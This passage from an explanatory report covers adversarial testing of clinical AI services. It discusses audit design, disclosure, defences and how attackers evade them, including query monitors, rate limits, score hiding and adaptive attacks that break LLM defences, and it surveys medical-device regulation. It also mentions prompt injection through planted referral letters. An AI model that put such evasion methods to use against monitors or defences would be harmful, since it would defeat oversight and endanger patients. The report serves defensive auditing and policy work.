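| **Results** | 12 of 300 melanomas changed to "benign", with the outcome for each picture |
| **Failed runs** | One decision-based run, whose edits were too small for the file format, and its repeat with larger edits |

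A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so the same seed normally produces the same attack. But if the service's answers vary, one different answer can change the rest of the search, so the auditor should also save the answers and the final edited pictures. A second team can resend those pictures to check the individual failures, then run new searches with other seeds to check the failure rate.

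The report should include failed runs so that readers can tell how many attacks the auditor tried and whether a low success rate came from a fault in the attack.

The conclusion should state the exact claim that the evidence supports. Suppose the maker has to show that the attack success rate (ASR) is below 5%. Three possible conclusions are:

- Pass: "The attacks succeeded on 2 of 300 melanomas (0.7%, 95% interval 0.2–2.4%). Version 3.2 met the 5% criterion for edits of up to 2 steps and 1,000 queries per picture. This result does not cover other versions, larger edits or attacks through the camera."
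- Fail: "The attacks succeeded on 33 of 300 melanomas (11.0%, interval 7.9–15.0%). The whole interval is above 5%, so version 3.2 did not meet the criterion."
- Inconclusive: "The attacks succeeded on 12 of 300 melanomas (4.0%, interval 2.3–6.9%). The true rate may be above or below 5%, so the evidence does not support the claim."

A result is also inconclusive if the attack can't fool a model known to be weak when that model is placed behind the service's own image processing. If there are too few cases, the parties can add more, but they should agree on the number in advance. An auditor who kept adding melanomas and stopped as soon as the interval fell below 5% would pass too many weak products.

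### Who receives the attack files

A picture that makes one service miss a melanoma may also work on another maker's service, and it may show an identifiable patient. The auditor should therefore share the working attack files with fewer people than receive the report.

The maker needs the full report and enough files to reproduce each kind of failure. The auditor should keep the other files for the retest, so that the maker can't train the model on them. The regulator or notified body should get the full report and be able to ask for the files. Hospitals and the public need the version, the test conditions and the results, but not the files. Naming the attack algorithms reveals little, since most are already public. The contract should specify before the test what will be published, or makers may publish only the passes.

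If the product is already in use, auditors usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The auditor reports the flaw to the maker privately, and they agree on a date by which the maker will repair the flaw and publish it. According to the trade magazine 24x7, US rules require device makers to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, including procedures for this kind of disclosure.

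Hospitals may need a warning before the repair is ready. The warning doesn't have to explain how the attack works, and hospitals could protect patients in the meantime by having a dermatologist check every "benign" answer. The contract should let the auditor report the flaw to the regulator if the maker misses the deadline, even if the law doesn't require the maker to report it. If the flaw is in a third-party model, its supplier also needs to know, because other products may use the same model.

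### Repairs and their costs

| Repair | How it helps | Main cost | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial training** | The model learns from attacked images with the correct labels | Longer training and often lower accuracy | Edits unlike those in the training |
| **Input cleaning** | Blurring or compression removes some edits | Loss of fine detail | Edits that resemble normal texture |
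| **Ensembles** | Several models, or several altered copies of the image, vote | Several times the computing | Edits that mislead most of the voters |
| **Less detailed outputs** | Attackers can't see small improvements | Clinicians lose the score | Decision-based and transfer attacks |
| **Rate limits** | Searches take longer | Delays for busy clinics | Attacks through several accounts |
| **Query monitoring** | The service detects series of similar uploads | False alarms and stored patient data | Disguised queries and edits prepared elsewhere |
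| **Input provenance** | A digital signature reveals changes made after capture | New equipment at every site | A sticker on the lens |
| **Clinician review** | A person can overrule the answer | Staff time | Errors that look plausible |

In each round of adversarial training, the maker searches for the edit that does the most damage and then adjusts the model itself to answer correctly anyway. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where L is the model's loss and the maximum is over every edit δ within the budget.

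*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training reduced attack success on a skin-lesion classifier by 58%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take 1.8 times as long. These figures are weak evidence because the paper gives few details of the tests on edited inputs, though it describes an experiment on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training images. It also states, in the same sentence, that a combined defence kept 89% of the original accuracy and that accuracy fell by only 3%.

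A loss of that size would still matter. If a repair lowered the skin-lesion service's sensitivity by 12 percentage points, the service would miss about 38 more of the 320 melanomas even without an attacker, whereas the attack in the example hid only 12.

### Three defences for thyroid ultrasound

Cleaning and voting take less work because the maker doesn't have to retrain the model. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, tested both on a U-Net, a common type of network for outlining structures in medical images. They trained it to outline thyroid nodules, using a public collection of ultrasound clips showing 192 nodules from 167 patients, and kept 31 nodules for testing.

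The model had an average Dice coefficient of 0.76 on unaltered images. The Dice coefficient measures accuracy as 2|A∩B|/(|A| + |B|), where A is the area inside the model's outline and B is the area inside the radiologist's. It is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap.

The attacker could see only the model's outline and had 500 queries per clip. The researchers designed two attacks:

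- The speckle attack adds noise that resembles speckle, the natural graininess of ultrasound, and concentrates it near the edge of the model's outline. The search varies the noise's strength, width and distance from the edge.
- The frequency attack separates the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It randomly shifts those in the middle range, which carry much of the tissue's texture, and then reassembles the image.

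They then passed the attacked images through three defences. Randomised preprocessing resizes and blurs the image in five random ways and averages the model's predictions. Denoising applies one fixed blur and then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The stochastic ensemble makes five copies of the image with random shifts, blur, noise and brightness, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

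The table shows the average Dice coefficient and, in brackets, how much of the loss each defence recovered.

| | Unaltered images | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 (29%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 (36%) | 0.67 (21%) |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 (28%) | 0.66 (8%) |

All three defences produced a statistically significant improvement against the speckle attack, but even the best left most of the damage. None did so against the frequency attack, though with only 31 nodules, that doesn't prove the defences were useless. For randomised preprocessing, the 95% interval for the change in Dice runs from −0.03 to +0.07, so the defence could have made the outlines slightly worse or recovered more than half of the 0.11 that the attack removed.

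Dietrich and McShannon call the harm from denoising unaltered images negligible because the Dice coefficient barely changed. But denoising these images raised the share of the nodule inside the outline from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered the share of the outlined area that was nodule from 0.81 to 0.76. The model was drawing larger outlines, which could mislead a doctor measuring a nodule's growth. Denoising had nearly the same effect on images from the frequency attack (+0.07 and −0.04). The researchers report that denoising recovered 88% of the nodule tissue lost to that attack, but much of this probably came from larger outlines rather than from removing the attack.

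The edits were also large compared with those in the skin-lesion example. The speckle attack changed some pixels by about 69 steps out of 255, and the frequency attack by about 23. The speckle images were 94% similar to the originals on a software measure, but the study reports no test of whether radiologists would still draw the same outline. Such a test matters because the speckle attack put its noise exactly where radiologists look for the nodule's edge.

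The main weakness is that the researchers prepared the attacked images once, on the undefended model. They consider this realistic when an attacker doesn't know about a new defence, but accept that an attack designed to get past it could do better. But an ordinary customer who attacked the defended service would send all 500 queries through the denoiser, even without knowing it was there, so the search would favour edits that survive blurring. The recovery figures are therefore probably too high for an attacker who can query the repaired service.

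### Making the search harder

Other repairs leave the model unchanged and interfere with the attacker's search. One adds random noise to the scores, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, say that shortening the scores or adding noise easily stops score-based attacks. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, say that attackers can average the noise away or send more queries. Whether attackers can do so in practice depends on the query budget.

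Javeri and colleagues instead change the scores to misdirect the attacker. Let f be the true gap between the model's two highest probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. Their defence chooses the returned probabilities to make ∇f·∇f̃ as small as possible, ideally negative, so that an edit that seems to help the attacker actually makes the attack harder. It keeps the same top label and limits the total change in the probabilities. In tests on everyday images, it reduced attack success without lowering accuracy. In a clinic, though, the altered probabilities are themselves a problem, because staff may use them to decide which patient to see first. The defence also does nothing against attacks that use only labels.

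Query monitoring looks for the many similar images that an attacker's search produces. One monitor, *Blacklight*, compares a short code for each upload with the stored codes of earlier uploads. It has cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). But Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, presented an attack that first probes the monitor to learn what it rejects, then chooses queries it will accept. This method raised attack success against recent monitors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

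Monitoring each account separately is weaker still. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises an earlier monitor for catching only a small share of an attack's queries, which let an attacker with several accounts continue. A rate limit on each account has the same problem, because ten accounts limited to 1,000 queries each can send 10,000 in total.

Monitors can also flag normal work as an attack. The thyroid collection has about 90 frames per nodule, many of them nearly identical. Lee and colleagues try to separate such series from attacks by checking how the scores change over time, because each query in an attack depends on earlier answers. Their monitor detected every attack in some tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless queries, compared with 42% for earlier monitors. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of harmless frames to be independent, but this may not hold for ultrasound, because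 the picture changes gradually as the probe moves. At 500 harmless series a day, a 6% false-alarm rate would mean 30 false alarms.

To limit the cost of clinician review, Dietrich and McShannon suggest that the service send an image to a person when the model gives different answers for slightly altered copies of it. An attacker who knows this rule could search for edits that produce the same wrong answer on every copy, so the auditor has to test for this attack too.

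### Testing with an attacker who knows the repair

A maker can easily block the particular attacks in an audit report, but an attacker can change methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's model, also warns that tests with unadapted attacks can overestimate a defence's security.

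A retest should therefore have three stages:

1. Resend the old attack files. This takes few queries, and any file that still works proves that the repair is incomplete. If none works, the repair may have blocked only those files.
2. Run the original attacks again from the start on the repaired service.
3. Redesign the attacks around the repair. Against a denoiser, the auditor can put the same denoiser in front of the surrogate models. Against random preprocessing, the auditor can average repeated answers. Against a monitor, the auditor can vary the background of each image or spread the queries over several accounts.

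For language models, Chase and colleagues recommend adding manual testing by experts, who can find odd behaviour that automated tests miss. They also caution that guardrails, which check for suspicious inputs or outputs, can't guarantee full control over a model.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources to find out whether a defence can fail at all. An audit tests whether it fails within stated budgets. A monitor that limits the billing clinic to 20 useful queries may be good enough for that threat model, even if an attacker with more resources could defeat it. The auditor should report the results both within the stated budget and against the stronger attacker.

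### A vendor that hides its scores

Suppose the imaginary chest X-ray service fails its first audit. Score-based attacks with 1,000 queries per film make it label 40 of 200 healthy films "pneumonia", an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% against a limit of 5%. The vendor removes the probabilities from the service's answers but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The old attacks need those probabilities and can no longer run, so the vendor says the ASR is now zero.

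The auditor first resends the 40 edited films, and the model still labels all 40 as "pneumonia". Hiding the scores made new adversarial examples harder to find, but any customer who made some before the update can still use them.

Next, the auditor checks whether the scores are still available elsewhere, such as in a developer interface, a downloadable report or the order of a worklist. If they aren't, the auditor runs two kinds of attack on the original 200 films. The auditor uses 50 of the 1,000 queries to try edits prepared on surrogate models, which succeed on 18 films, and the other 950 to run HopSkipJump, the decision-based attack, which succeeds on 6. Both attacks succeed on two of the same films, so at least one succeeds on 22 of the 200, an ASR of 11.0% (interval 7.4% to 16.1%).

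The repair has roughly halved the attack success rate for a new attacker, but the service still fails. A customer who saved probabilities from before the repair could also train a better surrogate on them, so the auditor should include such a surrogate in the transfer attack. If the vendor adds adversarial training, the weights change and the auditor has to restart the audit.

### When to test again

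| Change | Why the old result may not hold | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| **New weights** | Any answer may change | All attacks on new cases, plus the old attack files |
| **Changed preprocessing** | Edits that compression used to remove may now survive | All attacks, after a check on a known-weak model |
| **Replaced third-party model** | The new model has its own weaknesses | A complete new audit |
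| **New output field** | It may reveal a score or another useful signal | Attacks that use the new field |
| **New attack method** | The same version may now be easier to attack | The new method on the current version |

The maker may not know that a supplier has replaced a model. Chase and colleagues point to the purchasing clauses of ISO 13485, an international quality standard for medical devices, as a framework for requiring suppliers to report changes. The maker can write this duty into the supply contract.

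An update under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) needs no new submission, but it needs the same retest as any other update of its kind. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The maker can specify the attacks, their budgets and the highest acceptable attack success rate in the testing methods. Otherwise, an update could meet every requirement in the plan without an adversarial test.

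In the December 2024 text of this guidance, which was reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. This can catch small losses in robustness that add up. If three updates raise the ASR from 2.0% to 2.8%, 3.6% and 4.4%, each increase may look like chance, but the rate has more than doubled. The FDA also allows plans in which the model adapts differently at each hospital. An audit of one hospital's version would then be weak evidence about the others.

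A change that the plan allows can still give attackers a new opportunity. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the agency's example of a skin-lesion tool. Under the plan, the maker could extend the tool to more smartphones with suitable cameras, but would need a new submission to offer it directly to patients. An auditor should still test the additional phones, because each camera and its software may process an adversarial sticker differently.

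The maker will probably need a new submission before making a repair that the plan doesn't mention, such as adding a denoiser, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker who expects to need such repairs can describe them in the original plan, with tests for both robustness and ordinary accuracy.

If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release the update. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The plan should list in advance the faults that justify another run, so that a maker can't blame the attack software and repeat the test until the update passes.

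## What regulators ask for before approval

A maker can get approval for a clinical AI system in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without running an adversarial test, because no law there explicitly requires one. Regulators mention adversarial examples mostly in non-binding guidance.

Statutes and regulations are binding. Guidance sets out what a regulator recommends, but a maker may satisfy the law in another way. The regulator can still change or drop draft guidance, and it publishes discussion papers only to gather opinions.

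### The American statute

In the United States, the binding requirements are in Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress enacted them in December 2022, according to *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis. They apply to "cyber devices". Under the definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a cyber device must include software that its maker validated, installed or authorised, be able to connect to the internet, and have technical characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

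The skin-lesion and chest X-ray services would almost certainly qualify, since customers reach them over the internet. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) treats even a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet.

The maker of a cyber device has to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
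- release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- list the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones

None of these duties sets out a test. The duty to give reasonable assurance comes closest, because the maker needs some evidence to meet it, but the statute doesn't specify which attack to use, what budget the attacker has or who does the testing.

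The duty to patch is also hard to apply to adversarial examples. A patch usually corrects a mistake in the code and removes the vulnerability. A classifier's vulnerability lies in its weights, and a repair may only lower the attack success rate, for example from 11% to 4%, and may also reduce accuracy. The statute doesn't specify how to judge whether the remaining 4% is acceptable.

Section 524B applies when a device's maker submits an application to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service notes that exempting several types of AI radiology device from premarket notification had been under consideration. An exempt device needs no application, so the statute's requirements wouldn't apply to it, although the FDA's recommendations still would.

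### Tests that the FDA recommends

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the agency used a procedure meant for minor changes and technical clarifications. The revision aligned the guidance with new quality management rules, so it wasn't a response to attacks on AI.

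The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means recommended but not required. Lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) likewise conclude that the guidance requires no specific technical measures.

The agency does recommend several kinds of security test. The table applies four of them to the imaginary chest X-ray service.

| Recommended test | What a tester might do | Would it find an adversarial example? |
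|---|---|---|
| **Fuzz testing** | Upload thousands of broken or unexpected files | Very unlikely, because an edited film is a valid file |
| **Scanning for known vulnerabilities** | Compare the server's software with lists of published flaws | No, because the lists don't cover the model's weights |
| **Penetration testing** | Try to break into the image archive or another customer's account | Only if the agreed scope includes the model's answers |
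| **Threat mitigation testing** | Check that each defence works against the threat it is for | Only if the maker's threat model includes edited films |

The FDA also lists "robustness" among these tests, but next to fuzz testing with malformed and unexpected inputs. A service can pass such a test by rejecting a damaged file without crashing. An adversarial film is an intact file that the service reads normally but answers incorrectly.

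Threat mitigation testing is the most promising way to include an adversarial audit in an FDA submission. The FDA recommends that the maker submit evidence that its defence against each threat in its threat model works. If the threat model includes a clinic that edits healthy patients' X-rays so that the AI reports pneumonia, a black-box audit would supply that evidence. If the maker leaves this threat out, an FDA reviewer has to notice the omission.

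Makers should also describe how their systems withstand attacks that could harm many patients at once. The FDA gives the example of all the bedside monitors in a ward restarting together. A universal perturbation belongs in the same part of the submission, because one pattern can cause errors in many patients' images.

The FDA asks makers to state who ran each test and how independent the testers were from the designers. Independent testers may work for the maker, but the FDA says a third party may be necessary "in some cases". The maker should then submit the third party's original report, so that it cannot pass on only a favourable summary. For penetration tests, the FDA also asks for the testers' expertise, the scope, duration and methods, and the findings. This information would cover much of what an adversarial audit should report if query and perturbation budgets were added.

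One FDA recommendation works against regular retesting. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone, and it lets makers submit shorter security documentation for such changes. This makes sense for keeping intruders out, but retraining a classifier can alter its response to any edited image. If the skin-lesion service's ASR rose from 4% to 11% after retraining, the shorter documentation might not reveal it. The FDA does say it will consider known security concerns for any type of change.

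The FDA can still ask an individual maker for more. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of them through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a newly identified threat. In that case it may request more performance data, and if the data are inadequate, it would probably find the device not equivalent. The FDA could apply the same reasoning to a model that is easy to fool, but an example about encryption doesn't show that reviewers already do so.

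### A draft that includes model evasion

The FDA came closer to asking for adversarial testing on 7 January 2025, when it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft covers threats including data poisoning, model evasion and data leakage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on FDA draft Guidance on Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Model evasion means using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* describes the draft as a supplement to the general cybersecurity guidance.

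The law firm Hogan Lovells gives a fuller account in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The recommended defences include adversarial training, input checks and anomaly detection. Makers should submit threat models that cover AI-specific risks, along with fuzz and penetration test results. The account doesn't list an evasion test as a separate item, so a maker could discuss evasion in the threat model and still submit only conventional security tests.

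Comments on the FDA's draft guidance closed on 7 April 2025. A final version would make the agency's expectations clearer but wouldn't make a test compulsory, because final guidance isn't binding either.

Reviewers' questions may matter more to device makers than the draft's formal status. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices. Some surprised companies whose products don't connect to the internet. The firm gives no count, and it advises companies on such submissions, so its clients may not be typical. Its examples concern control of data, data poisoning and access to personal information. These suggest that reviewers are paying more attention to AI security in general, but not that reviewers are asking for ASRs.

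### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, such as language models that advise patients. The agency's web page says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

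The FDA's most direct suggestion of an adversarial test is in its discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists ten areas in which a maker might test a device before any clinical study. One is whether the device stays within its intended scope when testers try adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. A device would also do badly if it refused too many legitimate requests.

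Several other suggestions match the audit described in earlier sections. Testers would examine the finished product as customers will use it, not the underlying model alone. The maker would fix its methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The judges of the answers, whether people or language models, would be independent of both the device maker and the underlying model's developer. But without independent attackers, a maker could still choose weak attacks, and the judges would correctly report that those attacks had failed.

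Innolitics' list of ten areas includes repeated runs and reworded inputs but not edited images. A generative model that reads X-rays could therefore do well in all ten without being tested against the pixel attacks that worked on MedGemma.

According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA is also concerned that generative AI devices have too many possible inputs and outputs for conventional testing to cover a representative sample. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of questions. An adversarial search looks for one harmful outcome within a budget, which is a narrower aim than covering every input.

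The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The monitoring could involve repeating the original tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance. But a random sample could easily miss a rare attack. If an attacker plants instructions in 10 of 100,000 referral letters, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

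### Article 15 of the European AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The defences must include, "where appropriate", measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

The Act requires makers to have defences, but it doesn't require them to run a particular attack. It separately requires them to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, without saying that the tests must include adversarial ones. A maker would still find it hard to show that its defences work without attacking them.

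An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it under the Medical Device Regulation. Makers of most Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, can certify their own products, so those products generally fall outside this rule.

When the Act applies, the notified body checks compliance with Article 15 during its ordinary assessment of the device. It may ask the maker for further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the maker's are unsatisfactory. The notified body, which is independent of the maker, could therefore run an adversarial test, but it wouldn't have to do so for every device.

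These duties don't bind device makers yet. The Act originally applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed that date. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly. A maker therefore needs to check which text is in force when it applies for a certificate.

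The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, with attention to information security, and to verify and validate it. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples, but the state of the art changes, and a notified body would have a stronger case for requesting adversarial tests if careful makers commonly ran them.

### The British plans

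The United Kingdom is revising its rules for medical AI. The current Medical Devices Regulations date from 2002 and do not require adversarial testing. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission to advise on new rules, and its call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. The question was about regulation in general, so the answers don't show demand for any particular test.

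The Commission's recommendations to government appeared on 10 September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), with an official response to follow. *AI In Healthcare* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that all 44 have since been accepted. The Commission treated cybersecurity as a core safety requirement and asked for clearer expectations throughout a product's life. As Mills & Reeve describes them, these expectations don't include a specific adversarial test or an outside tester.

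Accepting a recommendation doesn't create a legal duty. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and an implementation plan in spring 2027. Those documents will show whether "clearer expectations" include attacks on the model itself.

The Commission also proposed staged authorisation, in which a maker releases a product in a controlled setting while gathering more evidence. A regulator could use the stages to limit the cost of an audit. A skin-lesion service might start in three hospitals where a dermatologist checks every answer, then undergo a full adversarial audit before it can advise patients directly. The main risk is that a temporary stage becomes permanent and the audit never takes place.

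According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission concluded that current approaches suit products that are easier to assess at a single point in time. A single adversarial test is also limited because it assesses a product at only one point in time.

Britain can already try out new tests in AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where makers and the regulator work through unsolved problems with real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and produced seven case studies, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* is not formal guidance. The agency has invited applications for a third phase, with themes drawn from the Commission's work. An adversarial audit would suit the sandbox well, because regulators could learn what an audit costs before deciding whether to require one.

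### An international draft

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* on 7 April 2026. The draft describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide whether to use it.

The draft's cybersecurity section deals mainly with poisoned data, but also warns that attackers may evade a model, copy it or extract information about its training data. It adds that people may mistake damage from poisoned data for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and equipment change. An edited image could cause the same confusion.

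The section on validation says makers can use stress tests to measure how well a model withstands noise, unusual inputs and adversarial attacks. It also calls red teaming valuable, but doesn't say that the team should come from outside the company. It recommends that makers tell users about the limits that testing reveals, so a hospital might learn that a product is easy to fool.

The draft places these suggestions under tests of the model and covers tests of the finished device separately. It notes that makers typically build a model into a larger product before deployment. A defence that works in the laboratory may be missing from that product, so the final version could usefully also recommend adversarial tests of the finished device.

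Even a final version wouldn't set the requirements for every country. China, for example, has its own review guidelines for AI devices, which makers have to consult separately to sell there.

### A country without a requirement

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, report that no framework in Nigeria, or in most of sub-Saharan Africa, requires adversarial testing before clinical AI goes into use. They argue that it should be mandatory to publish a map of how each such system's accuracy falls as attacks get stronger.

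Researchers trained a DenseNet121 classifier to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, and attacked 150 test images with a one-step gradient method. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2.1% of the full range, or about 5 steps out of 255. The classifier got 134 images right before the attack and 93 during it, so the attack succeeded on at least 41 of the 134, or 31%.

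Gabriel and Yusuf acknowledge that these were white-box attacks, and an outsider without the model's gradients might have less success. The model was also a research classifier trained on only 600 images, not a product in use. The experiment shows that one small model was easy to fool, but it provides little evidence about systems that Nigerian clinics might buy.

Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest that clinical AI may already be failing in routine use, but their experiment doesn't support this. They reason that compression and differences between scanners change pixels by about as much as an attack does. But an attack's changes are selected to do the most damage, unlike ordinary noise, and they didn't test random changes of the same size.

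Their test of defences has a similar gap. Blurring the attacked images lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 34.7%, about what guessing would achieve. They didn't report accuracy on blurred but unattacked images, so the model may simply be unable to read blurred X-rays.

In a test using 20 invented cases written in Standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, N-ATLAS, a language model built for Nigerian languages, diagnosed 17 correctly in Standard English but only 11 in Pidgin. Llama 3.1 fell from 16 to 13. The sample is small, but this kind of failure doesn't require an attacker, and any Pidgin-speaking patient could face it. A Nigerian regulator who could add only one new test might reasonably choose one that checks performance across these language varieties.

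### Should regulators require an audit?

The table shows where a requirement would have to start from.

| Text | Legal weight | Closest thing to an adversarial test | Role for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US: Section 524B** | Binding | Reasonable assurance of security | None specified |
| **US: February 2026 guidance** | Recommendation | Penetration, fuzz and threat mitigation tests | Third-party testers "in some cases" |
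| **US: January 2025 draft** | Draft recommendation | Model evasion as a listed threat | None in the lawyers' accounts |
| **US: August 2026 paper** | Discussion only | Adversarial prompts and prompt injection | Independent judges |
| **EU: AI Act, Article 15** | Binding, but not yet applicable to devices | Defences against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | Notified body can demand or run tests |
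| **UK: Commission's recommendations** | Accepted, but not yet law | Clearer expectations on cybersecurity | None in the lawyers' account |
| **IMDRF: April 2026 draft** | Neither regulation nor guidance | Stress tests and red teaming | None specified |

The best argument for requiring these audits is that makers have little reason to run them voluntarily. A maker that publishes an attack success rate of 11% for its product looks worse than a competitor that never ran the test, even if the competitor's is easier to fool. When Zbrzezny and Grzybowski offered to attack commercial eye-care models in joint studies, no company agreed. If every maker had to test, reporting an honest result would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

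A regulator also can't judge a defence well from a description. Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong before they were attacked. A maker can describe its defence accurately in the file and wrongly believe that it works, and only a competent attack is likely to reveal the mistake.

Cost is the most common objection. Innolitics argues that gathering evidence before approval can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and that regulators should rely more on monitoring after sale. The firm works for device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, and its argument is mainly about premarket studies in general. An adversarial audit is probably cheaper than a clinical trial. The queries can cost little, but confirmed cases and clinicians' time are likely to cost more, and that expense would be much harder for a small company to absorb than a large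 one.

Delay can also harm patients. Suppose the skin-lesion service would help clinics find ten melanomas a month that they now miss. If a failed audit held it back for six months, 60 patients would be diagnosed later. An intruder who altered 50 melanoma pictures with an attack success rate (ASR) of 4% would make the service miss about two. A regulator therefore shouldn't delay a useful product over a weakness that a simpler safeguard, such as a dermatologist's review, could contain until the repair is ready. The comparison would change if the attack were easier or reached more patients.

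Adversarial tests also become outdated quickly. An audit of GPT-5.4 that used only AnyAttack, a method from 2025, would have missed the weakness that O-Attack exposed a year later. Innolitics makes a similar point about all premarket studies, which measure one version months before launch. This is a reason to repeat adversarial tests rather than skip them. Monitoring can't fully replace them, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. Regulators could combine testing and monitoring by adding new attacks to the periodic retests that the FDA is considering.

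Regulators' most serious difficulty is that they have no agreed test to require. If they required only "adversarial robustness testing", a maker could choose the attack that made its product look best. For example, it could use SimBA instead of Square Attack on a product like the digit classifier that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested.

Requiring makers to test and disclose would avoid the need for a universal pass mark, which the evidence doesn't yet support. Makers of higher-risk products would report the attacks they tested, the attack budgets, the attacker's access and the results, and the regulator would judge these in light of the product's use. A maker that ran no tests would have to explain why. This would cost less than requiring an outside audit of every device, and reviewers could still demand one where the maker's own tests looked weak.

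American law may already allow such a rule, because Section 524B lets the government add cybersecurity requirements for these devices by regulation. It is less clear whether the FDA wants one. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want the agency to have new powers over AI devices while others consider its current powers adequate, and that the agency has recently loosened its approach in some areas. Congress has asked the FDA to assess whether it needs more authority, but only for monitoring devices already in use.

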